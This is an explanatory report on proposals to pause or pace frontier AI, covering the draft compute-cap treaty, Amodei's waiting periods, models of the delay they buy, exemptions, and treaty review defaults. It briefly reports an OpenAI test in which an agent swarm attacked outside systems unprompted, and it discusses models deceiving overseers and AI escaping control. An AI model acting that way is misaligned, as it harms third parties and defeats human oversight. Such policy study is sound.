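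Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, went much further in November 2025 with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An AI chip of the kind companies bought in large numbers in 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach the cap in about 29 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the cap. The treaty would therefore stop all frontier training but let people keep using existing models.

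A compute cap becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If researchers doubled training efficiency every year, after three years a run at the cap would produce a model that had once needed eight times as much compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) closer. Their draft would allow smaller training runs, have inspectors track chips, and keep the restrictions in place until development could go ahead safely. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

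### The 2026 calls to slow down

Pressure for restraint then grew inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies signed a joint statement, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). The statement's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now shows 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They fear that companies will soon automate AI research, and that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control.

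They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not call for a pause. Because the request was modest, it probably attracted people who disagree about when or whether to slow down.

Amodei asked for an actual slowdown two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by a test at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

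He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that studying the dangers of those early models was like learning about human psychology from bacteria. But he thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators inside each frontier company, let companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list four international agreements that he ranked from easiest to hardest:

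1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Testing of models before release.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. A substantial limit on the overall rate of development, which he called "full pacing, or even 'pause'".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within a day and promised to admit outside evaluators too. He said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that the tradeoff would be worth it. Musk also agreed. According to Stanciuc, the three men's companies build most of the leading American models.

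President Trump disagreed with the calls. When reporters asked him about them on 13 September, he said that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that would never happen.

On 29 September, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed a one-page accord on AI safety that he called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start".

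### Waiting periods and a delayed training run

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a law that would bar a company from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days after training it. A government agency could lengthen the wait. In the meantime, Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days, as an experiment.

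The company had also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI* that the run moved from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

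Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed the third reason. He doesn't explain in the same passage why he thinks a pause is infeasible, though in September he had stressed how hard it would be to verify that other countries were complying.

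### How much time would the waits buy?

A 14-day wait delays progress by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model lets them work 20% faster than the last. During the wait they do 14 days' worth of work at the old speed, when they could have done 16.8. Once they switch to the new model, they make up the missing 2.8 in a little over two days. The delay is longer if models improve more, and would be seven days if each one doubled the speed of research.

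*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tried to model the effect over several years and reached fairly similar results. Both used the forecasting model of Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm his.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
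|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are the middle of a wide range of outcomes, and they assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. He estimates by the same method that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues during the delay. Even if these estimates are far off, the waits would add much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

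Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but disagrees with Amodei about what they could achieve. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing only American companies cannot provide enough time. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

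The nuclear powers followed this order when they announced a halt to testing before negotiating a test-ban treaty. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project argues that the American government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likens Amodei's offer to slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. He calculates that if AI passed beyond human control after six more generations of Anthropic's models, six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days. This figure is generous to Amodei because it assumes no progress during the waits.

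Häggström also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors must do the same. He believes a company that might destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever others do. Amodei answers that a responsible company can improve the rest of the industry by example, and that this works best if the company is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by staying in the lead, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to go faster.

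### Where governments stood by early December 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government supports a pause. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) says that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and that in September Congress was divided and had passed nothing. By the end of November, calls for restrictions were growing in Washington, and the balance of power there was about to shift.

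China's foreign ministry responded coolly to the American executives. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026), and he called for open and inclusive development. China has some reason to distrust Amodei's plan in particular, because he wants Chinese cooperation on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on China.

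President Xi Jinping has been more receptive than Trump to limits on AI. During a visit to Washington in late September, he said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the next week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would roughly match the second of Amodei's four agreements, though exchanging methods would not commit either country to test anything.

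Other governments have asked for more. In September, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The *Statement* (2026) by Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, mentions these events and urges every country to halt the development of recursive self-improvement. But most of the 22 countries have no frontier AI company to restrain, so their declaration resembles the calls for a pause on deep-sea mining, which countries without mining plans could join while giving up little.

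### How AI differs from the older cases

Far more money is at stake in AI than in the older cases, which makes a pause harder to keep. Whaling needed subsidies to survive in Japan, and Antarctic mining has never earned anything. In late September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That round would be 400 times everything Stardust has raised for geoengineering. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, but warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

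Investors may tolerate short delays. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the waiting period and the postponed training run, according to Parekh. But a six-week delay hardly threatens the company's revenue. A long pause would deprive investors of much of the growth they had paid for, and they would lobby to end it.

Commercial interests also change who could enforce a pause. The United States pressed other countries to stop whaling by threatening their fishing industries, and it had no commercial whalers to protect. But it is home to most of the leading AI companies, so it would have to restrain its own industry before it could credibly press others to pause.

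AI's military value makes a pause harder still. Navies did not need whales, and the Antarctic Treaty had barred military activity from the continent before governments negotiated over its minerals. The OpenAI incident showed that AI agents can already break into other organisations' computers without being told to, so armed forces can hardly ignore them. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told Huamani and Chan that talk of an arms race with China creates an "existential adversary", which discourages cooperation.

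Amodei answers that rivals have limited dangerous weapons before. Cold War treaties capped missiles while each side kept its deterrent, and he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would likewise give up little advantage. The record of arms control supports him only modestly, since SALT II demanded little of the superpowers and several navies cheated on the stricter limits of the 1920s. Military planners may accept a mild slowdown, as Amodei says, but a pause would require them to give up much more.

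AI also changes much faster than the older activities did. The zero catch limits for whales took effect about three years after the vote, and the Antarctic mining ban took more than six years to enter into force. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm could be six to twelve months away, a treaty on either timetable would come too late. Negotiators would also have to define what they were limiting before new methods made their definition obsolete. The whaling ban has not had this problem in forty years because whales have stayed the same, but a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow more capable models every year.

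Speed might help in one respect, because governments may find it easier to keep a promise for the year or two Amodei hopes to gain than for forty years. This advantage disappears if Lifland is right that safety requires many years.

A pause should be easier to agree on because few actors can develop frontier AI. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord develop frontier models, and all five are subject to American law. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development. Whaling was similarly concentrated in 1986, but the three governments with the largest fleets could each exempt themselves from the moratorium.

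Because frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, a pause could not survive either country leaving. If one left, the other would have little reason to stay. The whaling moratorium, by contrast, outlasted Japan's departure because other countries had no wish to resume whaling. The number of companies capable of frontier development will probably grow as methods spread and computing gets cheaper, which would make a later agreement harder to reach.

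Frontier training needs large data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a ship taking whales at night, but it is much harder to observe what the chips are doing. Outsiders learned that Anthropic had postponed its November training run only when Amodei told them, on the last day of the month. Russia's Antarctic surveys pose a similar problem, because it is easier to follow the ship than to establish its purpose.

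Research inside a company is less visible than training. Inspectors who counted chips could not tell whether engineers had waited the required 14 days before using a new model to design its successor. A halt on very large training runs is therefore the easiest of the four measures to check from outside, while checking a speed limit on AI improving AI depends much more on people with access to the company's internal work.

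### Would a pause backfire?

Some critics think a pause would increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued this in a 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She wrote that safety researchers learn by testing capable models, so a pause would slow their work too. Development would also move to countries and organisations outside the agreement, which might take less care. Once the pause ended, progress could jump suddenly, because chips and ideas would have accumulated in the meantime.

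The last of these problems is known as overhang. Suppose the largest training run would normally grow fourfold each year. After a two-year pause during which factories kept making chips, a company could use sixteen times as much compute in its next run and skip the intermediate model that might have revealed a problem. The capability would arrive no earlier than without the pause, so the harm would be losing that possible warning. Governments could reduce this harm by restricting chips as well as training, or by raising the cap in steps.

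Whaling has a mild version of the same problem. Whale numbers grow while hunting is paused, so the gain from resuming grows every year. Large-scale whaling has not resumed, mainly because few people want the meat. Demand for AI is unlikely to fade in the same way.

The worry about less careful rivals depends on how many countries take part. It applies strongly to Häggström's view that companies should stop whatever others do. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness") argues against such a unilateral stop, and Mowshowitz was among those who replied. The worry applies less to the draft treaty, which would bind both leading countries, although a government that cheated could still gain a lead in secret. In the geoengineering cases, cancelling university experiments did little to encourage the start-ups, but those companies were not competing with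 Harvard for the same goal.

Even supporters of slowing down see some of these risks. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the employees' statement but said that pacing works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, fears that a few powerful laboratories in one country would use shared limits to set the rules for everyone else.

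Belrose's point about safety research was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers could spend years studying existing models, which even Amodei calls an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and the draft treaty would let them keep those models. But a pause would prevent them from studying dangers that appear only in more capable systems.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the ability to hold back AI development as one of three things that keep people safe, along with progress on making AI safe and the ability to measure its risks. In his account, restraint matters most when the other two cannot keep up. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to do a great deal of safety work, but people can still prevent them from taking control.

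On this account, a pause in 2023 would probably have come too early, because the models could not yet contribute much to safety work. A pause that began after AI had escaped human control would be useless. The best time to stop is inside the sweet spot, but nobody knows exactly where it begins or ends. Carlsmith's argument also depends on people using the time for safety work. If companies spent a two-year pause preparing to start the largest possible training run on the day it ended, they would bear most of the burden of restraint but get little of the benefit.

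## Which exemptions could an AI pause allow?

A pause on frontier AI would not stop all work on AI. People would want to keep using existing models, and governments would ask for exceptions for safety research, medicine and probably their armed forces. One loose exception can permit much of what a moratorium is meant to stop. Japan killed 36% of the whales taken outside aboriginal hunts between 1985/86 and 2022 under research permits, although the moratorium bound it for most of that time.

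### Four questions about an exemption

The older cases suggest asking four questions about any exemption: who grants it, who reviews it and whether the reviewer can refuse it, whether there is a cap on the total, and whether anyone may sell what it produces.

| Exemption | Who grants it? | Who reviews it? | Is there a cap on the total? | May anyone sell the products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling under special permits | The whalers' own government | Scientific Committee, which cannot refuse | No | Yes |
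| Subsistence whaling | The whaling commission, by a three-quarters vote | Scientific Committee, before the vote | Yes | Local use only |
| Antarctic mineral science | Each government, for its own scientists | Arbitrators, if another party complains | No | Not minerals, though survey data could help a future miner |
| Small geoengineering studies, under the 2010 biodiversity decision | Each government | No international reviewer | Only the undefined words "small scale" | No rule |

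Special permits for whaling leave nearly every decision to the government that issues them. The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's second Antarctic whaling programme in 2014, but only after nine seasons of hunting. Subsistence whaling is under much tighter control and has taken only about 340 whales a year.

Motive explains part of that contrast, because a village that has to use its catch locally has no reason to kill a thousand whales. The Antarctic exemption is loose too, yet nobody has used it as cover for a mine, which would probably lose money. The four questions help assess how easily an exemption could be abused, but whether anyone abuses it depends largely on what there is to gain, and in AI there is a lot to gain.

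### What the draft treaty bans, monitors and permits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with detailed rules on exemptions. A technical body would run the agreement under a council with only the United States and China as its first members, either of which could veto the body's decisions. Its main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

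| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run of up to 10²² operations | Free, without approval or monitoring |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods |
| Training run above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed, but any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a monitored facility |
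| Safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology | The technical body may allow runs above the ban, under its oversight |

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore easily complete an unrestricted training run but would struggle to complete a banned one.

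The ban is strict by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by then. Developers had published many of them for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies. The draft therefore lets people keep using these models but limits how much more they can be trained.

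Before a monitored run, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. The inspectors would not be allowed to take copies away. If a model showed worrying abilities during training, the technical body could order a halt.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would let developers spread training across unmonitored sites. The same rule covers work on better AI chips and ways to make them. The technical body would class each restricted topic as prohibited or controlled, and governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

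These rules are far stricter than those for special permits about who grants exemptions and who reviews them. But the draft doesn't cap the number of approved runs or prohibit selling the models they produce. The veto gives some protection, since each government will be suspicious of the other's requests, but the two could approve any number of runs if both wanted generous exemptions for their own companies.

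### The exemptions governments would ask for

*Safety research* is the closest match to research whaling, because one experiment can serve two purposes. A team that trains a larger model to find out whether it deceives its overseers also has that model to use afterwards. The draft explicitly exempts only safety evaluations, which are tests of a model. Other safety work above the limit could go ahead only if the head of the technical body judged it safe.

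*Small models* would need no permission, and developers could make and sell as many as they liked. This is reasonable while small models remain weak, since policing hobbyists would be expensive and intrusive. But developers can make a small model stronger by training it on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

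Adapting a large model also takes little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations, that is less than 10²³ operations, so ordinary fine-tuning would fit under the draft's limit for existing models. Fine-tuning above that limit would still need the inspectors' approval.

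*Specialised medical and scientific models* have to be for sale, or they would help few patients, but it is hard to decide which models count as specialised. The draft lists "scientific discovery" among the free applications, but AI research is also a science, and a model that plans chemistry experiments well might also plan machine-learning experiments. A reviewer could test what a model can do outside its field before anyone sells it, since a protein model that cannot write software, for example, is unlikely to speed up AI research.

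*Continued use of existing models* is the exemption worth the most money, and it might persuade companies to tolerate a pause. Scher and colleagues thought it was safe because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to help much in building superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker after Amodei's account of how companies used AI in 2026 to build the next generation of AI.

In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the same institute, Barnett (2026) argues that unrestricted use of existing models is acceptable only while none of them is catastrophically dangerous. Training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so controlling a dangerous model after training means monitoring far more places. Developers can also reach frontier capabilities without extra training by letting a model compute for longer on each problem, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).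 A pause that began now would probably have to forbid using existing models for AI research, while allowing most other uses.

*Military work* gets no exemption from the draft's limits. Sensitive sites would get more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Some governments may reject even this. Barnett warns that they may refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military data centres.

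A full military exemption would be worse than the one for research whaling. Each government would grant its own exemption, in secret and without a cap. A ban on sales would achieve little because armed forces can benefit from a model without selling it. Companies could also move frontier work into military contracts, much as Japan's Antarctic fleet switched from commercial to research whaling between one season and the next. If a pause is to restrain anyone, it can probably offer the armed forces lighter inspection at most.

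### Two ways to exempt safety research

Suppose a pause bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and States A and B each have five laboratories that want to run a safety experiment that uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Under the first version of the exemption, each state certifies its own research. Both states approve all their laboratories, which start immediately and don't show their code to anyone abroad. The ten runs use 3 × 10²⁵ operations in total, 1.5 times outside estimates for GPT-4. State B can see that State A's data centres are busy, but not what they are being used for. The next year, State A certifies a single run of 10²⁵ operations, and State B responds with a larger one. Neither state has broken the rule, and their laboratories can sell all the resulting models.

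Under the second version, both states must approve each run in advance, and nobody may sell the models. All the runs in a year may use at most 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in total, which is enough for four of the ten experiments. Reviewers have 60 days to choose the four.

The second version costs more in three ways:

- *Secrecy.* Reviewers from a rival state have to see the code and data, which contain much of what a laboratory knows about training models in general. They may remember what they cannot copy.
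- *Delay.* Every experiment waits up to 60 days. Without a deadline it could wait indefinitely, as the SPICE geoengineering team did before giving up on its balloon test.
- *Lost research.* Six experiments do not happen that year, unless laboratories make them smaller or several teams study the same model.

Self-certification avoids these drawbacks at first, but it gives each state a reason to suspect the other and a lawful way to respond. If the pause collapses as a result, safety researchers lose the time it was meant to give them. Joint approval is therefore the better choice for runs above the limit. Safety research on existing or smaller models could continue without such approval.

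Reviewers of AI experiments could use a test from the whaling judgment and ask whether a training run is larger than its stated question requires. They could do this before training starts, whereas the judges could apply the test only after Japan had killed thousands of whales.

### How a fixed compute limit loosens

Even if nobody gets an exemption, a compute limit grows weaker as training methods improve. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the limit matches an older run of this size:

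limit × *g*ᵗ

If efficiency triples every year, a limit of 10²⁴ allows after two years what once took 9 × 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues use the tripling figure, which comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly found that the cost of running openly available models fell about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

The latest estimate is slightly lower, at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives it from four earlier estimates. Three of these concern training, but the main one measures how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a given test score has fallen, so a limit on training may loosen at a somewhat different rate.

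Other estimates vary much more. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found gains of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant. Epoch AI's best guess for training is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecast about twentyfold over the following year. It looks at how little compute later developers need to match a level that others have already reached.

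The last column of the table shows how long it would be before a training run at the limit could match today's best model, assuming that model takes 10²⁷ operations to train.

| Source of the estimate | Gain per year | What a run of 10²⁴ matches after two years | Time until it matches 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 15 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 years |
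| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 10²⁶ | 3 years |
| MIRI | 20× | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 years |

A fixed limit might therefore hold back new frontier models for more than a decade, or for little more than two years. Better data would help, but it is scarce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured the rate that matters under a limit, which is how fast capability rises at a fixed training budget, but its estimates differed sixteenfold.

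The pause itself could slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past progress to a few changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that this progress would have looked far smaller if compute had not been growing. But negotiators could not rely on a slowdown, because Epoch AI thinks much of the progress came from better training data, which can help small runs too.

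Existing models could also speed up the gains. Tadepalli modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips or human researchers. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. A pause that capped compute but let companies use their current models for research would create similar conditions.

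A fixed limit on training compute would slow AI down even as efficiency gains loosened it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year. With efficiency also growing 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 157-fold in two years. Under a fixed limit, only efficiency would grow, by about sixfold over the same period.

To stop the loosening, governments would have to keep lowering the limit. If efficiency tripled yearly, the limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level after two years. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would also have to shrink, from 16 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips in offices and homes, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Chip performance per dollar is also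 rising by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI, so any given run costs less over time.

### Limiting capabilities instead

Some critics think compute is the wrong thing to limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk keeps changing. A pause could instead forbid models with certain capabilities, such as carrying out AI research unaided or helping someone make a biological weapon. Such a limit would not loosen as training improved, and it would allow large but harmless models.

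Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a rule based on what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. A developer might therefore discover that it had broken the rule only after training the model. Even if the developer deleted it, other states could not be sure that every copy was gone. Barnett notes that the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A model that passed the tests might also fail them later, after fine-tuning or with more time to compute.

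A compute limit is better for deciding which training runs may start, because inspectors can apply it in advance, but capability tests are more useful for deciding when that limit has become too high. The draft treaty combines the two by allowing its technical body to test models trained below the limit and propose changes.

In an emergency the head of the technical body could lower the limit at once, but the cut would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either could restore the old limit by withholding approval. Negotiators could avoid this by writing a falling limit into the treaty, much as the whaling formula lowers catches when a government stops doing surveys. A government that wanted a higher limit would then have to persuade the others. A cut of 60% a year, which would roughly match Tadepalli's central estimate, would lower the limit from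 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²³ after one year and 1.6 × 10²³ after two.

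## When should an AI pause be reviewed, and what if no one agrees?

What happens to the limits in an AI pause if the parties cannot agree at the review matters more than when the review takes place, though governments negotiating the pause would probably argue at length about whether to hold it after two years or five. If the limits continue by default, the parties that want to lift them have to persuade the others, whereas if the limits lapse, that task falls to the parties that want to keep them.

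The whaling commission promised to assess its moratorium by 1990, but its members never agreed on other catch limits, so the limits stayed at zero. The Antarctic mining ban also continues by default, and for its first fifty years the parties can change it only unanimously. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, instead had an end date. The two countries used the only extension it allowed, and its limits lapsed in February 2026.

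### How New START ran out

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which they agreed to in 2021, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Once that extension ended, the two governments would have needed a new agreement to keep the limits binding, even if both wanted to keep them.

By then the treaty was already weakening. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, blaming Western support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the caps on weapons.

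In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the caps for one more year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. In January he said, "If it expires, it expires" (DW, 2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February.

Trump then called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. American officials wanted it to cover Russia's tactical nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refused to join disarmament talks (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that negotiations should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi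 agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), which is much less than agreeing to cap warheads.

Putin wanted to keep the old limits for another year and Trump wanted better ones, but the treaty expired by default, which left no limits at all. If the default had been to continue, the limits would have stayed in force while the two sides argued. Inspectors still would not have returned, and either country might have withdrawn anyway.

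### Two blocs at year five

Suppose Blocs A and B begin a pause on 1 January 2028 that limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations. By January 2033 Bloc A thinks safety research has gone well and wants to raise the limit tenfold, to 10²⁵. Bloc B wants no change, and the two cannot agree.

| Default | Limit after 1 January 2033 | What Bloc A can lawfully do | Who has to make concessions? |
|---|---|---|---|
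| Expiry | None | Train models of any size at once | Mostly Bloc B |
| Continuation | 10²⁴ | Keep arguing | Mostly Bloc A |
| Continuation with a right to leave on four months' notice | 10²⁴ | Give notice, and train models of any size from May | Depends on what leaving would cost Bloc A |

If the limit expires by default, both blocs lose a limit that neither wanted to abolish. Bloc B would accept a limit of 10²⁵ to avoid that, so Bloc A can get nearly everything it wants by threatening not to renew. If the limit continues by default, Bloc A would welcome any increase, so Bloc B can offer a small one or none, though Bloc A may cheat if it feels trapped.

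The right to leave gives the blocs four months to find a compromise, perhaps at 5 × 10²⁴. If they fail and Bloc A leaves, Bloc B has little reason to keep the pause alone. When only two parties matter, an easy exit is therefore close to an expiry date. But Bloc A has to leave publicly and take the blame, so the pause survives if Bloc A is only mildly dissatisfied or its leaders are busy with something else. New START expired without either government having to do anything, whereas under this third rule the same inaction would have kept its caps in place.

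Moving the review to year three would start the dispute earlier without changing who has the advantage. But a review can still come too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals. In its main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

### What should have to happen before the limits rise?

A treaty could name a relaxation condition instead of a date, and its limits would loosen once that condition is met. Finke's July 2026 study deals mainly with these conditions. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a limit on training compute, which they would raise in steps, and that none of them can physically shut down another's AI development.

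The study surveys eight sets of treaties for rules on how they end.

| Treaty | How long it lasts | Has anyone used the right to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), a forerunner of New START | 15 years, then five-year extensions | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years, then until a member gave notice | Japan, whose notice ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years at first, now indefinite | North Korea |
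| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | No end date | No |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | No end date | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No end date | No |
| Paris Agreement | No end date | United States, twice |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | No end date | No |

None of them specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly cover states that want to leave before then, so negotiators of an AI pause would have little to copy.

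Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: does the condition track the real danger, even when companies or opponents of AI try to manipulate it?
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: does a government that changes its mind have a plausible way out?
- *Verifiability*: can every party tell whether the condition has been met?
- *Precedent*: have earlier treaties used something similar successfully?

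The criteria are listed in order of importance, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The ratings are one researcher's judgement.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits have no set end | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
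| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions for later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

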